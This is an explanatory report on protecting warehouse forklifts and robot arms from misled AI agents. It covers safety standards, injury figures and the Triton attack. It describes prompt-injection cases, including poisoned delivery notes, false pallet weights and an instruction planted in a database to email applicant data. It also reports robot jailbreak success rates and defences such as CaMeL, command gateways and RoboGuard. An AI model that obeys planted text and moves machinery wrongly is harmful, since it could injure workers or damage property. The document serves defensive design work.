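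ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) is its current edition, and it covers the truck as well as the control system and the area in which it drives. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute, lists the main operating requirements:

- The brakes must act by themselves if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering.
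- They must stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, under the conditions the manufacturer specifies for load, speed, floor and slope.
- The truck must stop if it exceeds its rated speed, and it must monitor its speed so that it stays stable, even during an emergency stop.
- The load must stay in position in every mode of operation, for example with the help of clamps or mechanical locks.
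- The truck must have an emergency stop.

These functions work regardless of what order the truck has received, and they tolerate some false data. For example, a truck designed to stop in time with its full rated load will still do so if the ERP system lists a 1,200 kg pallet as 700 kg, as long as 1,200 kg is within the rating.

Engineers also have to show that the safety functions are reliable. A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, defines performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest), largely by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper by the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists the minimum levels in the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, which the 2023 edition has replaced. The last column of the table adds the failure limits from ISO 13849-1.

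| Safety function | Minimum performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, detection of people, emergency stop | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Overspeed detection, controls that an operator must hold down in manual mode | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Load handling | b | Fewer than 10 |

The 20 forklifts in the fictional warehouse together run for about 146,000 hours a year. At the highest failure rate permitted for level d, one of the 20 would lose its braking function about once every seven years. At the highest rate for level b, the fleet would have roughly three load-handling failures every two years. These are dangerous failures, meaning that the function would not work when needed, so only some would lead to an accident. Pilz adds that level b is often too low for load handling, depending on the load's mass, position and energy.

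The risk depends on the building as well as the truck. In an example from Pilz, a truck that meets a person in an aisle may drive around them only if it can keep 500 mm of clearance. Otherwise it has to stop. The software that finds the way around has no safety rating, but the functions that stop the truck, adapt its speed and switch its protective fields need to be verified. Where the gap beside the truck is only 100 to 500 mm, the operator has to declare a hazard zone with warning signs and a maximum speed of 1.2 m/s. At that speed, the 4,000 kg truck has 2.9 kJ of kinetic energy instead of 8 kJ and, with the same half-second delay, stops in 1.3 metres.

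### The safety layer on a robot arm

A robot arm stays in one place, so a fence can keep people away from it. A new edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the arm, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its gripper, fence and neighbouring machines.

IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, lists default ratings for several functions in Part 2. A protective stop, which a gate switch or scanner can trigger, needs level d, while an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, needs level c. The installation must also offer a reduced speed of no more than 250 mm/s, also at level d. At that speed, an arm moves 12.5 cm in half a second, which gives a technician a chance to step back.

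When people work next to an arm without a fence, they rely on other safety functions. ISO's *Robotics*, the catalogue entry for Part 1, names two. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows down or stops as a person approaches. With power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person but must keep the force low enough not to injure them.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, Class I robots weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons (about the weight of 5 kg) and move no faster than 250 mm/s. The class depends on what the arm can physically do, so a speed limit in software does not turn a powerful arm into a Class I robot. The arms in the fictional warehouse, which lift boxes of machine parts, would be in Class II.

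Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, and that every robot maker still has gaps to close. It is also the first edition with cybersecurity requirements, although ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that they apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, Markus Winter cites the life cycle of many robot systems as a reason for smaller manufacturers to take attacks seriously too. A robot arm installed in 2020 may work for many more years without the newer safety functions.

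### Which harms the safety layer stops

The layer is designed mainly to prevent collisions with people it can detect. The table lists the harms a wrong movement order could cause and whether the layer would stop each one.

| Harm | Does the safety layer stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forklift runs into somebody in its path | Usually | The scanner detects the person and the brakes stop the truck in time |
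| An arm hits somebody who enters its cell | Usually | A gate switch or scanner triggers a protective stop |
| A load falls off or a truck tips over | Partly | The truck monitors its speed and secures the load, but may not know the load's true weight |
| A rack holds too much weight | No | Nobody is in the truck's path when it sets down the pallet |
| Incompatible chemicals stand side by side | No | The scanner cannot detect what the containers hold |
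| A truck or pallet blocks an emergency exit | No | A protective stop can itself leave a truck in front of the exit |
| A machine receives the wrong part | No | The arm moves the wrong part as safely as the right one |
| The whole site comes to a standstill | No | The layer treats a stopped truck as a safe truck |

The safety layer checks one machine's movement at one moment. Where the goods or machines end up can still overload a rack or block an exit, even if every movement was safe. ISO 3691-4 covers intended use and any misuse that the truck's manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A manufacturer can foresee people walking in front of the truck, but hardly which pallets a customer's agent will store next to each other.

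**Chemicals.** Chlorine bleach and acid release poisonous chlorine gas when they mix. If false master data lists an acidic cleaner as neutral, the WMS may put it beside bleach. The gas forms only once containers of both leak, perhaps weeks later, when no machine is moving. ISO 3691-4 excludes the additional hazards of loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids, bases and molten metals, and ISO (2025) lists the same examples among its exclusions for robot installations. A company that handles such goods with automated machines therefore has to assess these hazards separately.

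**Blocked exits.** Pilz lists trucks that stop at emergency exits among the danger spots an operator must address when planning a site. In a fire, people running past a truck would trigger its scanner, which would stop the truck where it was. An attacker could try to send many trucks to bays beside one exit, and the fleet manager would accept those tasks if the bays were valid destinations.

**Wrong parts.** Two grades of steel bolt can look identical. If the agent assigns the wrong pallet to a robot arm, the arm may build the weaker bolts into a pump that fails months later at a customer's plant. The arm may also load a part that is too hard into a press, which can break the tool and throw fragments. Record errors can disrupt the flow of goods even without an attacker. Rodríguez García and colleagues describe a large grocery retailer that had trouble with the rules for perishable food and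 for sending out the oldest stock first after it moved from an old system to a more advanced warehouse management system. A mistake in such rules could put spoiled food on a truck even if every machine moved safely.

A misled agent could bring the fictional warehouse to a standstill by creating pointless but valid tasks. The forklifts make 300 movements an hour, so 1,000 such tasks would take up the whole fleet for 3 hours and 20 minutes. The harm depends on the goods. A late pump would inconvenience most customers, but late medicine could endanger patients.

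### What happens to the altered-weight pallet

In the altered-weight example, a false record put a 1,200 kg pallet into a bay rated for 1,000 kg. Every safety function on the forklift could work perfectly during this trip. The scanner detects no obstacle in the aisle, the speed stays within its limit, the load sits firmly on the forks, and the forklift sets it down where the order requires. An emergency stop would help only if somebody pressed it before the pallet reached the rack, but nobody would have a reason to press it because the trip would look normal.

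The rack will probably not collapse at once, because manufacturers build in a margin above the rated load. But part of that margin is meant for dents, loose fittings and knocks from forklifts. The false weight also applies to every later pallet of these housings, so if the WMS fills all five levels of one rack section with them, the section holds 6,000 kg instead of 5,000 kg. Weeks later, the rack may collapse after a forklift bump that it would otherwise have survived.

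A collapse could do more damage than a collision. A 1,200 kg pallet on a shelf 6 metres up has about 71 kJ of potential energy, nearly nine times the kinetic energy of the loaded truck at 2 m/s. The pallet could also fall on somebody in the next aisle, where no truck is driving and no scanner would detect them.

The false weight can also endanger the truck. ISO distinguishes a truck's rated capacity from its actual capacity, which depends on lifting height, load position and any attachments. A truck that can safely lift 1,200 kg to a low shelf may be able to lift only 1,000 kg to the top one. If the software chooses the top shelf because the load is recorded as 700 kg, the truck could become unstable with its mast raised. A truck that weighs its load could block the lift and reveal that the record is wrong.

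### Injuries from forklifts and robots

Official injury figures show how dangerous the machines are in ordinary use. None of them measures harm caused by AI.

In the United States, forklifts and similar powered trucks were the source of 84 deaths at work in 2024, according to the National Safety Council, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data. *2026 National Forklift Safety Day Statistics* (2026), from the materials handling trade association MHEDA, gives 67 for 2023. Over the two years together, there were 25,110 cases in which an injured person missed work, changed jobs temporarily or worked with restrictions, including 15,460 in which the person missed work. These figures include trucks with human drivers and don't count automated trucks separately.

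*Protecting workers from workplace transport*, from the national safety regulator HSE, reports that moving vehicles of all kinds struck and killed an average of 21 workers a year in Britain over the past five years, or 16% of all fatal injuries at work.

Figures for robots are older and less complete, partly because injury records have no standard code for robots. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of these deaths and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power.

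The 84 forklift deaths in a single year are about twice as many as all the robot deaths Layne found. These figures can't show whether robots are safer than forklifts, because neither source includes the number of machines in use or the hours people spent near them.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) also covers less severe injuries. Of the 1,076 claims it found, 85% involved only medical treatment or at most seven days off work. Six cases of permanent total disability made up almost half of the total cost. Mobile robots accounted for only 64 claims, and employers in transport, warehousing and utilities accounted for four. The number of claims fell by about half over the 20 years, and the researchers think safety standards may have contributed. The figures do not cover warehouses that bought their robot fleets after 2020.

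Maintenance was under way in 24 of the 41 fatal accidents that Layne found, often because somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. During this work a person is inside the fence or under the forks, where the designers did not expect anyone during normal operation. A wrong movement order could therefore do the most harm while a technician is working on a machine that still has power. If the technician has cut the power and locked the switch, no order can move the machine.

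### Gaps in the safety layer

In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a warehouse worker at a US water-bottling company, with no attack involved. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe what investigators believe happened in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. The truck had stopped and sounded its alarm because its sensors detected an object, probably a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. The worker tried to remove it without pressing the emergency stop. He was likely bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensors' path. Once the plastic was gone, the truck automatically resumed its job, and the forks came down on him.

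The sensor and the stop both worked, but the sensor did not cover the space under the forks, and the truck started moving again once the sensor detected a clear path. The 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 has a clause on avoiding automatic restarts.

Raised and wide loads cause a related problem. A scanner covering a flat area near the floor may miss a load that sticks out at chest height. ISO defines a truck's path as the area that the truck and its load sweep, so a wider load needs a wider protective field. If a truck selected its field using the pallet width in the master data, and that width was listed as 80 cm when the load was actually 120 cm wide, the load would stick out 20 cm farther on each side than the field allowed for.

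Other gaps depend on the site. Pilz warns that some objects are hard to detect and that people can step into a truck's path from around a corner. It also warns that operators may have to reduce detection where trucks pick up or set down loads, because a truck must get close to the rack. If a wet floor halved the braking rate in the earlier calculation, the truck would need 5 metres to stop instead of 3, and a 3-metre protective field would be too short.

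Safety equipment around robot arms can also fail to protect a worker's hand, because a system that only detects a whole person entering an area can react too late. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US safety regulator OSHA, concludes that collision avoidance needs to detect individual hands and limbs, and that measures that take effect after contact should focus on preventing finger amputations.

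People also configure scanners wrongly. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study by the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, found that users often ignored the extra distance that manufacturers specify for measurement errors. This can leave an unprotected strip along the edge of the field. If the field reaches too close to a wall, the scanner occasionally mistakes the wall for an obstacle and stops the truck. These needless stops give staff a motive to make the field smaller.

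### Triton and attacks on safety controllers

An attacker can also target the safety equipment directly. The best-known case is Triton, malware that intruders installed in 2017 on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, were there to shut the process down if it became dangerous. They were separate from the controllers that ran the plant, much as a forklift's safety scanner is separate from its navigation.

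The intruders got through the company's network to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. A key switch on the controllers was set to allow programming, so the intruders could load their own code. The controllers detected a fault and went into their safe state, which shut down part of the plant. Staff had not found the malware after a similar shutdown two months earlier, but this time investigators did. Nobody was injured. If the code had worked as intended, the intruders could have disabled the protection unnoticed and then caused a dangerous condition through the ordinary controls.

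The Triton attack exposed a limit of the reliability ratings, although it involved no language model and targeted a process plant rather than a warehouse. A performance level reflects how well a safety function copes with faults in its own parts and design, so the figure of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours does not account for someone rewriting the program. Protective fields are also software settings, and anyone with the password and a connection to the scanner may be able to shrink them.

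In the fictional warehouse, none of the agent's tools can reach a scanner or a safety controller. An attacker who wanted a forklift to drive into someone standing in plain view of its scanner would therefore have to mislead the agent and also break into the equipment on the truck. To overload a rack, the attacker would only have to supply a false weight.

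## Which system designs limit what a misled model can move?

A company that connects a model to its forklifts should assume that someone will sometimes mislead the model, because even the best published test results cannot rule that out. But the company can decide in advance how much a misled model can do. It can limit the model's permissions, the ways outside text reaches the model, the orders that reach the machines, and the network that carries those orders. Most of these limits apply even if nobody notices the attack.

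### Narrow rights

An agent should have its own identity in the ERP system and the WMS. If it works under a shift leader's account, the log doesn't show which of the two created a task, and the company can't block the agent without locking out the shift leader. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. Security teams therefore also have to verify who the agent is acting for and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds.

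One way to set such bounds is to grant the agent rights for a single task. When delivery 881 arrives at the fictional warehouse, the program that starts the agent could let it read that delivery's documents and create at most two transport tasks for its pallets within the next ten minutes. A poisoned delivery note could then cause at most two wrong movements, both of pallets from that delivery. An instruction to send every pump pallet in the warehouse to bay 12 would fail, because the agent has no rights over the other pallets.

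The program has to derive these rights from the event that started the job. If the agent can request more rights after it reads the delivery note, the note can influence what it requests. Somebody also has to define the rights for every kind of job, and the agent gets stuck when a job doesn't go as expected. For example, if a delivery is ten boxes short and the replacement pallet is in another rack, the agent's rights don't cover that pallet.

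If the agent can give only task-level orders, the fleet manager sets the route and speed, but the agent can't ask a forklift to drive slowly with a badly packed load. The company can restore that option by adding a field that accepts only "normal" or "fragile" and having the fleet manager lower the speed for "fragile" loads. A misled agent could then slow the forklifts down but couldn't make them drive faster than usual.

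The agent in the fictional warehouse can edit a pallet's recorded weight and start its movement. If the company splits these rights between two agents, neither can lower a recorded weight to get its own rejected task accepted. The split alone does not protect against the false delivery note, because one agent would still enter 700 kg and the other would choose a storage bay for that weight.

The company therefore also has to hold back the new weight until a scale or a member of staff has confirmed it. Until then, the WMS can use the higher of the old and new weights. If that is 1,200 kg, the WMS would not offer a bay rated for 1,000 kg. The drawback is that pallets that really have become lighter occupy the strongest bays for a while.

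### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term **lethal trifecta** for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker's text can make such an agent look up confidential data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. But blocking the agent from sending information out of the company doesn't by itself stop an attacker from using it to move a pallet.

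Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

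The agent in the fictional warehouse has all three properties, because it reads suppliers' documents, can see the company's records and creates transport tasks. Removing its access to private data would satisfy the rule, since Meta's diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, labels every combination of two properties as safe. That is too permissive for machinery, because an agent that reads delivery notes and creates transport tasks can send a forklift to the wrong place without seeing any confidential record. If the company counts the WMS itself as a sensitive system, however, such an agent still has all three properties.

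A better split lets one model read outside text and gives another the power to act. The first model reads the delivery note and has no tools. It returns only an item number, a quantity and a weight, each in a fixed format. The second model never receives the note and creates the task from those values. Because each field accepts only a number, a sentence in the note addressed to an AI system can't reach the second model, but a false number still can.

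The words "within one session" also leave a gap in an ERP system. If the agent saves a haulier's remark in an order record on Monday, a new session can read it on Thursday without opening any outside document. Read literally, the rule would allow the agent in that session to see private data and create tasks. The company has to treat any field that can hold outsiders' text as untrustworthy input, however long the text has been there.

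### CaMeL and plans written in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, is the best-known design that enforces this separation in software. It uses two models. The privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens the outside text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. For a delivery that may be incomplete, a simplified plan could look like this:

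```
note    = read_document("delivery 881")
count   = extract(note, "number of boxes")
missing = boxes_ordered("delivery 881") - count
if missing > 0:
    create_task(replacement_pallet, bay_for_order)
```

The function `extract` calls the quarantined model. If the note also says that all pumps must go to bay 12, the forklifts are unaffected, because no line of the program sends pumps there and the quarantined model cannot add one. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and it checks the company's rules before every tool call. One such rule could forbid writing a weight into the master data if it came from a supplier's document.

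Without such rules, false data can still do harm. For example, a note that falsely gives a count of zero would make the forklift fetch a replacement nobody needs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this **branch steering**. The attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can supply information that selects one of the steps already in it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections with comparable task performance in AgentDojo, a test with office tasks such as email and banking. Later tests with several agents showed a larger loss of usefulness and a gap in the protection.

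CaMeL's protection has a gap when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one could send messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The coordinating agent planned to pass on a summary with the words "Send this summary to Julie". The messaging agent received the summary, including the planted instruction, as part of its trusted request, and added the email to the outside address to its plan.

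The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted request at the boundary between two agents. They also prove that whenever an agent can include what it has read in a request to another agent, some request exists for which the system as a whole loses its protection, even if every agent keeps its own. An ERP agent that describes a task in plain language to a robot's own model would have this weakness.

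Multi-CaMeL splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on anything a tool has returned. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instruction and writes its plan without access to the values.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security with 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. They measured usefulness on 112 industrial equipment tasks from AssetOpsBench, such as finding the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor.

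| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL in each agent | Industrial tasks completed, no CaMeL | Industrial tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Industrial tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
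| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

No attack succeeded against any of the models with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without protection, so the test does not measure how much CaMeL would help it against stronger attacks. The task completion rates have a margin of error of roughly six to nine percentage points, so the small differences between the last two columns are unreliable.

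Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data, and the data then required a step that the plan did not include. In some other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The coordinating agent's program carried on because it had no step to detect the substitution. In a warehouse, a fixed plan could likewise use the stock count of a neighbouring rack, so a defence against attackers can introduce ordinary errors.

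The loss is larger for an agent that operates software through the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard test. Because the planning model could not see the screen, it had to plan for pop-ups, failed clicks and programs that might already be open. Its plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo. A company that wants this protection should therefore give its agent ERP functions to call, such as "create transport task", rather than have it click through the forms that staff use.

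CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, so a plan may already have changed several records by the time a rule stops it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of all the states the plan can pass through. A program called a model checker then searches the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can write a better plan.

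Such rules can cover the order of steps. For example, a rule can forbid any plan that stores a pallet before the forklift has weighed it, or any plan that changes an item's weight and then moves that item. The method simplifies loops by assuming they can repeat any number of times, so it will reject some safe plans.

### The command gateway

A command gateway checks the finished movement order, so the wording of the text that led to it does not affect the check. The gateway contains no AI. Engineers write its rules, and it rejects every order that the rules do not explicitly allow. The table gives a short rule set for the fictional warehouse.

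| Rule | Condition for passing an order on | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed zones | The destination is on the list for this truck, and no other truck is waiting beside the same emergency exit | Trips into closed areas, blocked exits |
| Load limit | The pallet weighs no more than the bay can hold | Overloaded racks |
| Rate limit | The agent has created fewer than 30 tasks in the past hour | A flood of pointless tasks |
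| Storage compatibility | The goods may stand next to what is already in the neighbouring bays | Acid beside bleach |
| Fresh data | The truck's last status report is less than two seconds old, and the order has a new number | Orders based on an old position, repeated orders |

With the rate limit, a misled agent would need over 33 hours to create 1,000 pointless tasks, and they would never take up more than a tenth of the fleet's 300 movements an hour. The limit would also delay genuine work on days when many deliveries arrive at once.

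The freshness rule matters because a truck driving at 2 m/s can be 10 metres from where a five-second-old report places it. The rule also blocks a valid order that an intruder records and resends later.

Every rule will sometimes reject a legitimate order. If the gateway wrongly stopped 1% of the 6,000 daily movements, staff would have to handle 60 cases a day and would soon want the rule relaxed. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone testing such a safeguard report false stops, delays and completed ordinary tasks as well as prevented attacks, because a gateway could prevent every attack by rejecting every order.

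Rules that limit a forklift to permitted bays would still let it take the wrong pallet to one of them. The company can reduce this risk by requiring every task to match an open order or an announced delivery. An instruction to send all pumps back would then fail because no return order exists. This works only if the agent cannot also create the return order.

The closest tested design to this gateway comes from network security. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed protective measures for small networked computers under attack. A fixed program selected the final measures from a catalogue of ten and rejected combinations that conflicted or needed too much computing power. An attacker could distort the models' proposals but could not add a measure to the catalogue.

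In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, every combination that the fixed program activated was free of conflicts and within the limits. This was expected, because the program rejects all others. The runs confirm that the program worked, but not that it chose the best measures, and they involved no machinery. The guarantee also holds only if nobody has tampered with the catalogue or the program. A warehouse gateway has the same weakness, so its rules need better protection than the orders it checks.

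### Letting a solver plan the movement

The company can also limit the model to stating a goal and leave the calculation to conventional software. The model might write "pallet 7 in bay 12 before 2 p.m.", and a solver then finds a route that avoids closed aisles and other trucks. For a robot arm, the model specifies the box and its destination, and a motion planner calculates joint movements that keep clear of the fence and the rack. If no permitted solution exists, the solver returns an error and the machine does not move.

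*Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in a simulated warehouse. A small language model turns the operator's goal and the system's state into settings in a fixed format, and other software acts on them. Reflexes, such as stopping when the robot touches an obstacle or tightening its grip on a slipping object, run on the robot itself.

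A solver keeps a misled model from choosing a dangerous path as long as the constraints are correct. It has no information about whether the goal makes sense, so if the model gives it the wrong bay as a destination, it will plan an efficient route there.

### RoboGuard

The gateway's rules are fixed, which suits a warehouse with numbered bays. A robot that moves through changing surroundings may need rules that depend on what is around it. For example, "do not endanger anyone" has to become "do not enter this corridor" when somebody is standing in it.

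*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that limits what a misled model can make a robot do. A second language model receives general safety rules and the robot's current map of places and objects. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in that situation and writes the results as constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never go to region 2". An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against these constraints and, if the plan violates any, replaces it with one that complies.

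The guard never receives the user's request, so an attacker cannot use the request to give it instructions. This separation probably matters more than the choice of model, because the planner and the guard in the experiments were both GPT-4o, and the attacks misled the planner almost every time.

The researchers used the seven harmful tasks from the earlier robot jailbreak study, in ten wordings each and three simulated environments. That made 210 trials per type of attack.

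| Attack | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full view of the guard and the map | not applicable | 5.2% |

In one set of tests, removing RoboGuard's written reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. On a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests made using the RoboPAIR attack. Without it, the robot had carried out all of them. With only 35 trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 8%. RoboGuard also allowed all ten safe tasks.

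The final program enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the remaining failures came from constraints that the guard omitted or got wrong. In some cases the guard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Ravichandran and colleagues also state that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. If the map wrongly shows an aisle as empty, the guard has no reason to close it. The attackers in their tests manipulated requests and could sometimes see the map, but they did not falsify it.

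Liu and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model, the same style of instructions or the same false data. They suggest combining fixed rules, a model's judgement and a record of where each piece of information came from.

### A prompt and validation framework for mobile robots

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler combination in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*. GPT-4o received camera images, a picture of the lidar readings and written instructions, and had to steer a small robot to a red can. The robot could move a certain distance, turn or stop. Their framework added a warning that the instructions might come from an attacker, a memory of earlier commands and their results, and a fixed distance check.

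The check works directly with the lidar. For a planned movement of length *d*, it requires that

measured distance − *d* ≥ safety distance

in every direction within a set angle of the robot's heading. If an obstacle is 1.5 metres ahead and the safety distance is 0.5 metres, the robot may move 1 metre but not 1.2. After a rejection, the model gets up to three more attempts before the mission ends.

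The framework rarely raised false alarms, but it detected only 30% of openly harmful instructions, such as driving until the robot hits something, and 32% of instructions that quietly diverted the robot from the can. Without the framework, the model detected 25% of the first kind and none of the second. Dorzhiev's text filter for the label-reading robot performed much better, but it also missed some reworded instructions.

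The protected robot nevertheless did better than would be expected from these detection rates. Its score, which combines progress with task completion, was about 0.50 under openly harmful instructions, the same as without any attack. The unprotected robot scored 0.22. Under the diverting instructions, protection raised the score only from 0.13 to 0.23. In a small test with a real robot, it raised the score from 0.36 to 0.50 under openly harmful instructions and from 0.25 to 0.32 under diverting ones. A distance check can prevent a collision even when the attack goes undetected, but it has no effect on an instruction to drive safely in the wrong direction.

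Average response times in the simulation rose to between 6.6 and 7.1 seconds, so on a forklift this kind of check would have to finish before the trip starts. Zhang and colleagues also treat every turn as safe. That may be reasonable for a small robot, but a forklift turning in an aisle swings its load and rear end sideways.

### Network separation

A gateway protects the machines only if every movement order has to go through it. If an intruder can log in to the fleet manager or send commands straight to a forklift, the gateway's rules have no effect. The flaws in the Unitree Go2, some of which gave attackers direct control, show that a robot's own app or cloud connection can provide a way around the gateway.

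The agent needs the locations of pallets and trucks, but it can get them without a connection into the OT network. A program inside that network can regularly send a copy of the data to a server in the buffer zone, where the agent reads it. Sites that need a stronger barrier can use a data diode, a device that physically transmits in only one direction, so that nothing can come back along the same line.

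Transport tasks have to travel the other way, into the OT network. The agent can leave them in a queue in the buffer zone, and the gateway on the OT side fetches them. The gateway accepts only the few fields that a task needs. An intruder who takes over the agent's server could submit tasks, but could not connect to a forklift or change its scanner's protection zone.

No outside party should have standing access. When the forklift maker needs to repair the software remotely, somebody at the warehouse opens a connection for that job and closes it afterwards. This makes support slower, particularly at night. A cloud service that controls robots is harder to fit into this arrangement because its purpose is to send orders from outside. The site can still open the connection itself and pass incoming tasks through the same gateway.

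The agent also works with slightly old data. A 30-second-old copy is good enough for choosing a bay but not for judging whether an aisle is free, so the gateway should make its own checks with live data from inside the OT network.

### The altered weight again

None of this stops the altered-weight order if the checks use the ERP record, which lists the 1,200 kg pallet as 700 kg.

| Measure | What happens to the order | Result |
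|---|---|---|
| Rights for one task | The job covers this pallet and its storage | Passes |
| Separate agents for records and movements | One enters 700 kg and the other uses the figure | Passes |
| Plan written in advance | The plan already includes updating the weight from the note | Passes, unless a rule rejects weights from suppliers |
| Gateway with the ERP weight | 700 kg is below the limit of 1,000 kg | Passes |
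| Check of the robot's plan | The route and the destination are permitted | Passes |
| Network separation | The task arrives through the permitted queue | Passes |
| Gateway with a load sensor on the forks | 1,200 kg is above the limit of 1,000 kg | Stopped |

The forklift can weigh the pallet only after lifting it, so the gateway has to check the order in two steps. VDA 5050 allows this because a forklift drives only the released part of its route. The fleet manager first releases the route as far as the pickup point. The forklift lifts the pallet slightly and reports its weight. The fleet manager then releases the rest of the route only if the gateway approves. If the report does not arrive, the forklift waits with the pallet just above the floor.

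Sensors are never exact, so the gateway needs a safety margin. If the sensor can be wrong by 50 kg, the gateway should accept readings only up to 950 kg for a 1,000 kg bay. The pump housings would read at least 1,150 kg, well over that limit, and the gateway would reject them. It would also reject some pallets that weigh between 900 and 1,000 kg, which would then need a stronger bay even though this one could hold them.

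The sensor helps because the agent has no tool that can change its reading. The reading must go straight from the truck to the gateway, since a value that passed through the ERP record could change there. The bay's weight limit needs the same protection. An agent that can edit master data could raise it from 1,000 to 1,500 kg, and the gateway would then accept an overweight load even if the reading was correct. The gateway should keep its own list of limits, which engineers copy from the load signs on the racks.

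As a general rule, a check must not rely on records the model can change, either directly or indirectly, for example through a second agent that accepts its updates. Two checks that read the same record provide no more protection than one.

Some facts are hard to measure on the spot. No sensor on a forklift can distinguish an acidic cleaner from a neutral one, so the storage rule has to rely on a record. The company can keep the hazard classes in a separate table that no agent can edit and only trained staff update. If a product is not yet in the table, the gateway should reject the order and refer it to a person.

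### Do the limits remove the benefit of using a model?

Critics of strict limits can argue that software with fixed rules already moves pallets, and that companies want agents for the cases the rules don't cover. In those cases, the next step often depends on what a supplier has written. CaMeL performs worst when this happens, because it has to write the plan before it reads the document. Across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed industrial tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average.

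For the strongest models, the security gain also looks small compared with the loss in completed tasks. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, while multi-CaMeL lowered their task completion rates by 20.5 and 8 percentage points, respectively. However, 1.5% of 949 attacks is about 14, and an attacker can reuse any that works. The measured rates also apply only to the attacks tested, whereas a plan that cannot change protects against new wordings too.

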